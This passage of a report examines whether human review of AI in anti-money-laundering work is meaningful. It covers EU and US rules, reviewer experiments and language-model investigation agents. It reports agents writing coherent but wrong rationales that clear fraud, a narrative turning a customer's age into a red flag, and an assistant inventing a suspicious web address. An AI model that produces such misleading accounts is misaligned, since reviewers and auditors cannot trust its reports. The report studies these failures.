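The European bank whose model closed a fifth of its alerts might therefore be allowed to keep using it that way. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because monitoring is one of the due diligence measures and a bank that lets software close alerts is monitoring those customers less. The better reading is probably that closing one alert is a result of monitoring, while moving a customer into a group that the bank monitors less reduces monitoring. A model that did both would need a person only for moving the customer.

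Article 76(5) doesn't define "meaningful", but the intervention's stated purpose is "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". An employee who approves 300 automated refusals an hour can't be doing that. The reviewer needs enough information to tell whether a refusal is wrong, and the power to reverse it.

The right to an explanation also makes it harder for banks to rely on unexplained scores. Suppose a bank refuses an account to a café owner because a model gave her a risk score of 83. She can't do much with the number alone, but if the bank tells her that the model treated her as a currency dealer, she can show that she sells coffee. Her challenge would also give the bank evidence that a decision was wrong, which it rarely gets. This evidence would be skewed towards wrongful refusals, though, because a launderer whom the bank wrongly accepted has no reason to complain.

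Customers can't use this right to find out about a suspicious activity report. The exception is sensible, since an explanation would warn a launderer. But when a bank closes an account because of the same facts it reported, its explanation may have to leave out the main reason.

### Whether the AI Act covers money-laundering software

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must allow those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also allow them to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

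The AI Act's requirement that people be aware of automation bias is modest, because an investigator with a few minutes for each alert may understand the bias and still have no time to look for contrary evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a duty aimed mainly at providers neglects causes of bias where people use the system. The Act separately requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

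Money-laundering monitoring probably isn't high-risk at all. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the nearest one is assessing people's creditworthiness, from which the European Union (2024) exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise separates credit scoring from fraud detection that European Union law provides for. Another recital keeps the administrative analysis that financial intelligence units carry out under anti-money-laundering law out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. (These units are the government bodies that receive banks' reports.)

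A bank can't assume that the fraud exemption covers its monitoring for money laundering, because laundering is not the same as fraud. But it doesn't need an exemption, because this monitoring isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The law firm William Fry takes this view in *High risk AI in financial services*, except for systems also meant to help evaluate customers in one of the listed ways. For example, a bank that used its laundering scores in loan decisions could turn a monitoring model into a credit model.

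Such a bank would have trouble getting an exemption. The Act has a "filter" that exempts some listed systems whose role is minor, but a listed system that profiles people remains high-risk, and scoring customers by their behaviour is profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have separate sections on the filter and its exception for profiling.

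The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

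The European rule that mentions automation bias probably won't apply to most monitoring software. The European rule that does apply to banks doesn't define a meaningful review, so banks have to work that out themselves.

### American guidance that banks may ignore

In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their model-risk guidance, the main US text on validating models, which had shaped bank practice since 2011. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering compliance, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year.

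According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors. To validate a model, a bank mainly checks whether its design makes sense for its purpose (conceptual soundness) and compares its results with what happened (outcomes analysis). The bank should also have clear policies on who is responsible for what.

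To check the conceptual soundness of a random forest that scores alerts, like the European bank's, a bank would ask why each input should be related to laundering. For outcomes analysis, it would check whether high-scoring alerts led to reports more often than low-scoring ones. This comparison is fair only if the investigators hadn't seen the scores.

The guidance also leaves out much of the software in this field. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They plan to ask for information about banks' use of both. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a rule that flags three cash deposits just under $10,000 is not a model. Bank of America's points system, which had the most expensive threshold in the history of American monitoring,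 might not have been a model either, although the bank did write validation reports on it.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a move towards flexibility.

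The Bank Secrecy Act still applies, so that flexibility doesn't protect a bank whose monitoring fails. The examiners' manual still calls for management to document its thresholds and have them independently tested. After the Bank of America penalty, Legal 500 advised banks to have empirical support for their thresholds and risk weights and to revisit both as their risks change. A bank would be unwise to treat the April guidance as permission to stop validating.

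### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

Current US rules require an anti-money-laundering programme to have internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and independent testing (Legal 500, *AML Compliance Failures*, 2026). In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed keeping these requirements and adding an explicit test of whether the programme is effective.

Under the proposal, a bank establishes a programme by designing it reasonably around a documented assessment of its risks, and maintains it by carrying it out "in all material respects". If a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take major action over how the bank runs it only for significant or systemic failures.

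Two of FinCEN's examples closely resemble the cases of U.S. Bank and Bank of America. If a bank's testing shows that a type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, its programme isn't reasonably designed. A bank may also be failing to carry out its programme if it consistently ignores warnings because it no longer has enough resources. Examiners would also check whether the bank's spending decisions follow from its risk assessment. Both banks would probably still have faced enforcement under the higher bar.

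FinCEN also encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI, and promises that responsible experiments won't in themselves increase the risk of a major penalty. It shares some of the industry's worry that model-risk guidance is "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to money laundering. The required parts of a programme don't include human review of each alert. The closest American equivalent is a legal requirement that people in the United States, within reach of the regulators, be responsible for the programme as a whole.

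Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these rules as proposals on 26 October and noted that the Federal Reserve had published a matching proposal in July.

### The Dutch bank that wanted to use its own data

Unenforceable guidance can still matter a great deal, because a bank has to satisfy its supervisor long before it reaches a court. The Dutch online bank bunq experienced this when it disagreed with DNB, the Dutch central bank, about how to establish why a customer wants an account.

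DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer for the purpose and nature of the account. According to the technology magazine Computable, bunq believed it could gather this information in other ways, such as by analysing data. A launderer can give a false purpose, such as "household expenses". Data on how a customer behaves are harder to fake, but the bank may have few such data on the first day.

In 2019, DNB instructed bunq to change its customer due diligence. The case went through the Rotterdam district court to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, which ruled on 18 October 2022. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, the tribunal accepted bunq's method of establishing the purpose of an account but found that the bank had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from.

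That day, bunq (2022) called the ruling a historic victory for modern technology. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) listed the breaches the central bank had proved, which also involved the owners behind corporate customers and politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, who need closer checks), and acknowledged that it had not sufficiently substantiated others. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The tribunal accepted a method, and a bank can use an acceptable method and still do other checks badly. DNB fined bunq under the anti-money-laundering law in May 2025 and ruled on the bank's objection that October in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

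The ruling shows what a bank risks by relying on its own analysis, although it concerned new customers rather than alerts. For about three years, the supervisor's view mattered more than whether the method worked, and few banks want to spend that long in court against their supervisor. A compliance manager may therefore prefer a questionnaire that DNB likes, even if a model would catch more launderers.

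### Professionals who reviewed a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human reviewers correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The participants did not review alerts, but lending decisions are fairly similar to decisions about whether to accept a customer.

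The researchers first needed applicants whose true quality they knew. They had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a borrowing game. Each player received a loan of 100 units, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return. The average was 108. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of random forest to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

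The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw a grade for each applicant, broken down by characteristic using LIME, a feature-attribution method. Their pay depended on how many sums their chosen applicant had got right or how much money the applicant had returned. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

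This warning made little difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without an AI, they had somewhat favoured women over men. The fair AI removed that preference. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men, led them to discriminate against women and also against Italians. The fair AI didn't remove nationality bias, since Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

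Even when the AI's recommendations clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, and those with an AI earned no more than those without.

People can reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. Suppose an AI wrongly prefers the man in 100 pairs of equally good applicants, each made up of a man and a woman. Reviewers who follow it 55% of the time, whatever its reasons, will pick 55 men and 45 women. They have weakened the bias without detecting it, and they weaken good advice just as much. To correct the AI, they would have to reject its bad recommendations more often than its good ones.

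The experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to compliance work. Applicants were strangers described by six characteristics, and reviewers had no way to find information the AI lacked, whereas an investigator can, for example, look up a customer's restaurant. The researchers also had no separate data on which to test their models, so following the AI may have looked more profitable than it would be with new applicants.

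Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that more information wouldn't solve every problem. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the study, found that the interviewees generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. Money-laundering specialists have described much the same deference to their organisations.

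In the newer experiment by Belton and colleagues, British consumers often missed errors in a lender's reasoning, which also suggests that reviewers do not reliably catch mistakes.

### Responsibility without the means to disagree

Supporters can defend human review without claiming that people are good at spotting errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and less bias. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection publication, notes that people may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. A named reviewer answers to them for the decision and writes down a reason that auditors can check. Reviewers may also have information that the software lacks.

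Critics reply that a bank can name a reviewer without giving that person any real chance to disagree. Suppose an investigator gets 40 alerts in an eight-hour day, each with a recommendation from a model. Agreeing takes five minutes, but disagreeing takes 45 because the investigator has to gather records and justify the decision to a manager. Agreeing with all 40 would take 200 minutes, leaving 280. Each disagreement takes an extra 40 minutes, so the investigator can disagree with at most seven recommendations a day. If the model is wrong about ten, at least three mistakes will stand under the investigator's name, however skilled the investigator is.

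The evidence only partly supports the critics' fear about blame. The individuals penalized in the American cases were senior managers, but under British law an investigator can be liable for an honest mistake. Banks can also discipline staff without anyone outside the bank knowing.

The critics have better evidence on whether human review catches errors. The argument about responsibility is sound, but it supports human review only when the reviewer could have decided differently. Otherwise, the reviewer's name in the file makes it harder to see that the mistake came from the model, or from the manager who allowed 12 minutes for each alert.

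### How a bank could show that its review is meaningful

Banks can easily count how often reviewers override the software. An override rate of zero over thousands of decisions would be a bad sign, unless the software was almost perfect. But a higher rate proves little, as hospital drug alerts and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both show. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and three reviewers check them:

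| Reviewer | Recommendations overridden | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Overrides only errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The last two reviewers have the same override rate, yet one is perfect and the other is worse than no reviewer.

To tell them apart, a bank needs cases with known answers. It can create some by seeding, which means slipping test cases into the normal queue. For example, it could take an old case that ended in a conviction, change the names and dates, and give it a low risk score. It would also need innocent cases with high scores, and correctly scored cases so that a reviewer who overrode every score would not pass.

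If the bank seeds 50 wrong recommendations and reviewers correct only ten, the true correction rate is probably between 11 and 33%. That is precise enough to conclude that the review isn't working. To find out why, the bank might repeat the test and give some reviewers twice as long for each alert. If those reviewers correct far more, the problem is time. Otherwise, they may lack information or may not believe that their manager wants them to disagree.

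While the AI Act was still a draft, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing human oversight. It cited the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. A human was formally in charge, but a simple test would have shown that nobody can take control in that time.

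Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest reviewing the overrides to find biases in people and faults in the AI. They would like people to override for reasons that only a person could judge. A bank could ask reviewers to record the fact behind each disagreement, such as "The customer opened a second branch in March", rather than an impression such as "Score seems too high". A colleague can verify the fact, and the model may have lacked it.

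Seeded cases test only the kinds of laundering that the bank already knows about, and staff who recognise a seeded case will try harder than usual. Someone also has to remove the cases before an investigator reports an invented customer to the authorities.

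## Language-model agents that investigate alerts

An investigator who receives a risk score still has to investigate the alert. Software firms now sell agents that do much of this work. An agent is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a customer database or a web search. It selects a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it can write up the case. Bretton AI says in *AI agents for financial crime compliance* that its agents investigate alerts from a bank's monitoring software, gather evidence from several systems, and draft a full report for review.

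Suppose a bank's software flags three cash deposits of $9,500. A language-model agent looks up the customer and the past deposits, then writes half a page saying that the customer runs a restaurant, that the deposits match three years of takings, and that the bank should close the alert. Instead of doing that research, the investigator checks whether the agent's facts are true, whether they support its conclusion, and whether it left anything out, such as the restaurant's closure in January. Omissions are the hardest fault to notice, because every sentence on the page can still be correct.

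The comment in the file also becomes less useful to an auditor when an agent drafts it. A comment that an investigator wrote shows at least that the investigator thought of a reason. With an agent's draft, the auditor can't tell from the comment whether someone spent 20 minutes checking it or nobody read it.

Bretton AI (2026) says its agents complete the repetitive first reviews of alerts, while people lead the escalated investigations. Yet the accounting firm Kaufman Rossin, which validated the agents, lists mandatory human review before final decisions among the agents' controls, according to The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents*. The two descriptions are compatible only if a person also reviews the alerts that an agent recommends closing. Bretton's customers already include the broker Robinhood and Coastal Community Bank.

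It is unclear how much work agents could save. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells financial-crime software, that false positives take up about 27% of anti-financial-crime teams' hours. On that estimate, even an agent that handled every false alert perfectly would free only about a quarter of a team's time. The paper also cites a February 2026 commentary suggesting that many uses of agents in finance are still closer to decision support than to autonomous investigation, though this is the commentator's impression and not based on a count of banks.

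### One investigation, step by step

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, from July 2026, tested an agent on simulated mobile-phone payments, for which it is known whether each one is fraudulent. A classifier first gave each payment a probability of fraud. The agent then investigated a sample of the uncertain ones, those between 0.2 and 0.8. It ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. It had four tools for gathering evidence and had to finish with a written rationale and a verdict of "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate".

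One of these payments was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 in the simulator's currency. The agent handled it as follows:

1. It retrieved the transaction. The amount was around the top 6% for withdrawals, and the money went to an account with an opening balance of zero.
2. It retrieved the classifier's score, 0.677, with a feature attribution. The two inputs with the most weight both pointed towards fraud.
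3. It looked up the accounts involved and found that the recipient had received money from nine different senders.
4. It compared the payment with past payments whose outcome was known. The nearest legitimate one was at a distance of 0.014 and the nearest fraudulent one at 0.072 (a smaller distance means a closer resemblance).
5. It returned a verdict of not fraud.

The payment was fraudulent. The rationale called the classifier's score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders "could suggest a suspicious pattern", but it gave more weight to the payment's resemblance to a legitimate one. A hurried reviewer would see a balanced account of the evidence.

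The comparison in step 4 may be weaker than it looks. Legitimate payments are far more common than fraudulent ones. If the agent's collection of examples reflected this, almost any payment, including a fraudulent one, would closely resemble a legitimate one in the collection.

### A coherent case for the wrong verdict

The agent investigated 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, and got 39 right (65%). The classifier alone got 43 right (71.7%) when any score of at least 0.5 counted as fraud. The two disagreed on eight payments, and the agent was right about two of them. In all eight, the classifier scored the payment as fraud and the agent cleared it because it resembled a legitimate one.

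Eight disagreements are too few to prove that the agent was worse. If each had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. But the agent had more to work with than the score alone, and there is no sign that it used the extra material well. According to the study, this is partly because all four tools drew on the same data as the classifier. An agent that could find out that a restaurant had closed would have information the classifier lacked.

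The share of fraud in the sample also matters, as it did in the experiments with fraud analysts. The agent cleared six of the 30 frauds after the classifier had caught them, and two of the 30 legitimate payments after the classifier had wrongly flagged them. In a similar set of uncertain payments, only about 0.18% were fraudulent. At that rate, 100,000 payments would include 180 frauds. The agent would let through 36 frauds that the classifier had caught, but it would also clear about 6,650 legitimate payments that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The 6,650 estimate is based on just two payments, so it could be far off. Still, a bank that judged agents by accuracy alone might well choose this agent, because it would be more accurate than the classifier even though it let a fifth of the fraud through.

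The study describes the agent's coherent rationales as "a source of misplaced confidence", but no human reviewers took part, so it didn't measure anyone's confidence. All six times the agent overturned a correct decision, it wrote a coherent rationale for the wrong verdict. That is a good reason to expect misplaced confidence among reviewers, but it would take an experiment to show how many of them the rationales persuade.

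The agent never chose to escalate, so its decisions did not show which cases most needed a person. The researcher tested an added rule that sent a payment to a reviewer when the agent disagreed with a fairly decisive classifier score (at most 0.35 or at least 0.65). The rule picked out two payments, and the agent was wrong about both. But 15 of the agent's 21 errors were on payments where it agreed with the classifier, which a rule based on disagreement cannot catch. The researcher also designed the rule after seeing the results, so it may work less well on new cases.

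### A month of written narratives at OCBC

The language model in the money-mule system from *Detection, Attribution, Narration* has a narrower task. It only explains why another model flagged a customer and doesn't look anything up, so less could go wrong.

The system runs at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Each week, a classifier scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases using 280 inputs, and cases that score at least 0.8 become alerts. SHAP then identifies the ten inputs that mattered most to each score. The language model receives these inputs with their values and weights, and writes a short list of red flags. Under its instructions, it may cite only those ten inputs and may not speculate. An analyst reads the result and decides whether the customer is a mule.

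The paper reports one month in production with three full-time analysts. The share of justified alerts rose from 61% to 89%, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Confirmed mules therefore increased from about 129 to about 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. Analysts also said the narratives drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor.

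Most of the improvement in precision probably comes from the classifier, because it flagged the customers before the language model wrote anything. In a test on cases from December 2025, 91% of the customers it flagged were mules. But analysts had reviewed those cases, so the test isn't independent of their judgment.

Analysts had the narratives in front of them when they decided which alerts were justified, as with the European bank's risk labels, and nobody measured how the narratives affected those decisions. If the narratives led analysts to confirm five innocent customers in every 100, the bank would count those five as mules. It also retrains the classifier on confirmed cases, so the classifier would then flag more customers like them.

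The narratives seem likely to push analysts towards confirming an alert. The language model is prompted for suspicious patterns or red flags that explain the customer's score, but not for innocent explanations. According to one narrative in the paper, "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", which could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. The classifier's most influential input is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years are probably the customer's age. If so, the language model misinterpreted an ordinary fact about a person as a red flag. The analyst confirmed the alert and may have been right to, because the narrative also mentioned a sudden rise in transactions.

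Before choosing a language model, the developers had evaluators score narratives from three candidates without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-OSS-120B won, scoring 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. Common errors across the three models included exaggerating an input's weight, sometimes tenfold. All 20 alerts in the comparison concerned confirmed mules. Alerts about innocent customers are more worrying, because a model that looks only for red flags can still write a plausible list of them. With about 33 false alerts a month, the bank would soon have enough real examples to check.

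### How often models get an investigation right

Newer language models are much more capable than Llama 3.3, but they still do poorly on whole investigations. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports results from L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. The benchmark tested 14 models on 79 first-line investigations of money-laundering alerts. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that the bank could defend. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%).

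On average, models made the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. The other 37% reached the same decision with an inadequate record. These are a particular problem for human review because an investigator who agrees with a recommendation has little reason to study the argument for it. The inadequate record then goes into the file, where an auditor may find it a year later.

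The benchmark is weaker evidence on whether models are worse than people. The analysts' decisions seem to have been used as the correct answers, and Randall gives no pass rate for people who investigated the same cases. Another group of analysts might have disagreed with the first on many cases, and busy investigators don't always write defensible records either. Bretton also sells agents to banks, so it benefits if banks conclude that a general-purpose model isn't enough by itself.

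Even without a human baseline, the benchmark's other results matter for reviewers. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from errors of judgment rather than errors in the data, so a reviewer who checked every amount and date in those cases would often find nothing wrong. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity. Missed escalations are more dangerous because a case team reviews needless escalations, while closed alerts usually don't get a second look. The average pass rate for cases with ten or more counterparties was 13%.

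All 14 models failed the same 24 cases, or 30% of the total. A bank could not catch one model's mistakes on these cases by asking another. Some of the 24 may have had a disputed answer, though, since a wrong answer key would also make every model fail.

Other tests had mixed results. Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best got about one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). But Taktile (2026), another vendor, found that agents did better than human analysts at searching for negative news about 47 real businesses. The agents' evidence scored an average of 14.6 out of 20, compared with 13.5 for the analysts' evidence.

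These results may not conflict, because searching for evidence is a different task from deciding what it means. An agent can read 50 news articles thoroughly and still misjudge whether a director's old lawsuit matters. Taktile reports that its agents also did better on risk calibration, which requires some judgment, but judging the risk in a set of news reports is a narrower task than deciding on an alert.

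The agents' findings were also only 83% consistent when Taktile ran the same search again. According to the company, senior compliance analysts disagree with each other about as often. But an investigator who dislikes a colleague's answer can't easily keep asking other colleagues, whereas one who dislikes an agent's answer can rerun the agent in a minute and keep the version that allows the alert to be closed. A bank that uses agents should therefore keep every draft.

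*AMLBench* (2026) tests agents on real cases of laundering through blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. The agent must submit the transfers it considers relevant and its reason for stopping. This format would help reviewers because they could check the transfers against the ledger, and the reason for stopping would offer some protection against omissions. For example, if the agent stopped because the money reached an exchange, the reviewer would know where to continue.

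### Security analysts who came to expect the assistant

The fullest evidence on how people use an agent's drafts comes from computer security. Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an assistant called the Companion for the security operations centre of a large American university (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The centre's analysts, mostly students, decide whether alerts about possible attacks are genuine and write a report on each one. They are a useful comparison for compliance staff, but they don't work under compliance regulation, and no examiner reads their files for signs of money laundering.

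The researchers worked in the centre for about 14 months and offered the Companion to experienced analysts during the last four. The Companion looked up the devices and internet addresses in an alert, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of those analysts used it on 100 of the alerts.

At first, analysts hardly used the Companion. It reported its findings as text, which analysts wouldn't accept even when the findings were correct. One repeated every search by hand, which defeated the purpose of having an assistant. After four weeks in which analysts used it on only three alerts, the researchers changed the Companion to attach a screenshot of each source it consulted. Use then rose, and in the last four weeks analysts ran 48% of the centre's alerts through it. The researchers made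 other improvements during that time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

Screenshots helped because the language model couldn't produce images, so a picture of a website had to be real, whereas the model's written description could be false. Analysts could confirm a finding at a glance and attach the screenshot to their own report, as they had always done.

A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In one case, the alert's background notes linked to an example of malicious software. The Companion looked up the example, correctly found that it was malicious, and reported it as though it were on the university's computer. A screenshot of that search would be authentic, so an analyst could spot the mistake only by following the Companion's reasoning.

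### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 91% of their reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They often kept the investigation and deleted only the recommended action. When the Companion's verdict was "uncertain", analysts closed 26 of 40 alerts as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of internet connection, which looks odd on most networks. The Companion lacked the analysts' knowledge that such connections are normal at a university where students experiment with their own devices.

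Banstola and colleagues take these changes as some reassurance against overreliance, but nearly all of them went in one direction. Analysts never added an action that the Companion hadn't recommended, and the paper's counts imply that they kept all 38 of its verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts at the centre are harmless. But no independent analysts reinvestigated the alerts, so the study can't show whether the analysts were agreeing with correct verdicts or had stopped checking for wrong ones.

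For a bank, those 38 alerts would be the most important to recheck. Investigators must give a reason when they overrule an agent's recommendation to escalate, but not when they accept a recommendation to close. Models in Bretton's benchmark also missed necessary escalations more often than they made needless ones.

Analysts also removed the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. They may have resolved the doubt with their own knowledge, as with the students' devices. If a bank investigator did the same without recording what resolved the doubt, an auditor reading the report would not know there had been any.

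Human review clearly succeeded at least once. The Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from. The researchers found no other invention of this kind in the records. The analyst's question is encouraging, but analysts sent follow-up messages about only 17 of the 108 alerts.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, and they reused more of the drafts when they had. The median similarity between a draft and the final report was at least 98% under an analyst's own instructions, compared with 70% under the original ones. Much of the difference may come from layout. But analysts could also change the order of searches and when to abandon a line of inquiry, and a compliance department would want to approve those changes. Otherwise, an investigator who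 found the search for related companies tedious could switch it off and receive shorter, cleaner drafts.

By the end, whenever the Companion was offline, analysts asked when it would be back, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." (A ticket is the centre's record of an alert.) Another told researchers that they would trust it more if they could "see the pathway" to its conclusion. The three main users estimated that it saved them 30 to 50% of their time, but these estimates are rough because nobody timed the same analysts without it. One of the three said they used the saved time to analyse alerts in more depth. That would be the best outcome for a bank too, but investigators would have time for it only if managers didn't give them many more alerts.

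The setting may have made these analysts unusually careful. They chose when to use the Companion, knew that it was experimental, and used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues point out that attitudes could change if managers formally approved such a system. In a bank, an agent's draft would carry the employer's authority, and anti-money-laundering specialists already describe a fear of departing from their organisation's framework.

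### Checking a draft against its evidence

Software can make some of the reviewer's work easier by checking the draft first. Torres and colleagues propose a detailed way to do this for money-laundering alerts. Their system gathers the relevant transactions, customer details, policies and similar past cases, and gives each item a label. The language model may use only these items and must cite their labels. It must also list evidence that contradicts its recommendation and evidence that is missing.

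Suppose the draft on the restaurant says that three deposits, T1 to T3, total $38,500. A checking program confirms that the deposits exist, but finds that three deposits of $9,500 total $28,500. It returns the draft to the language model with a note about the error, and the model writes a new draft.

The system then tests whether the recommendation depends on the stated reasons. If the draft recommends closing the alert because the customer runs a restaurant, the system removes that fact and runs the model again. The recommendation should then change, or at least become less certain. If the model still recommends closing the alert and just gives a different reason, the original recommendation didn't depend on the restaurant.

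Torres and colleagues tested three versions on synthetic data:

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited items support | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rate of numerical errors | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Escalations that were justified | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |

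Giving the model labelled evidence made the largest difference. The last two rows show that the best version was still wrong in nearly half of its escalations and missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, although almost all of its citations were genuine. Checking citations can show that a draft's facts come from the file, but not that they were weighed sensibly. That fits Bretton's finding that most models' wrong decisions were errors of judgment.

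The paper says that every version with a language model went through the checking program, which rejects citations that don't exist, so it is odd that 38% of the citations from the model alone didn't exist. The paper also doesn't name the language models it used, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

No investigators took part, and Torres and colleagues leave expert review to future work. It isn't clear that reviewers would do better with these drafts. Working citations save time for an investigator who follows them, but a page full of them may persuade a busy investigator that someone has already checked the draft. The Companion's screenshots are the closest thing to a test on working analysts, and that study measured whether analysts used the drafts but didn't measure whether they caught the errors.

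A bank could test whether citations help investigators catch errors by adding drafts with deliberate faults to its queue. One draft might give a wrong total, another might leave out the restaurant's closure, and another might have every fact right but recommend closing an alert that plainly needs escalation. Some investigators would receive the drafts with citations and others without. Citations should help most with the wrong total. They would probably do little for the missing closure, since a draft has no citation for a fact it omits.

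The bank should also test a version of the agent that gathers and cites evidence but makes no recommendation. The security analysts often used the Companion in roughly this way, relying on its evidence but making the final decision themselves. If investigators caught more of the planted faults without a recommendation, the bank could keep most of the time saved on searching and leave the decision to the person who signs it.
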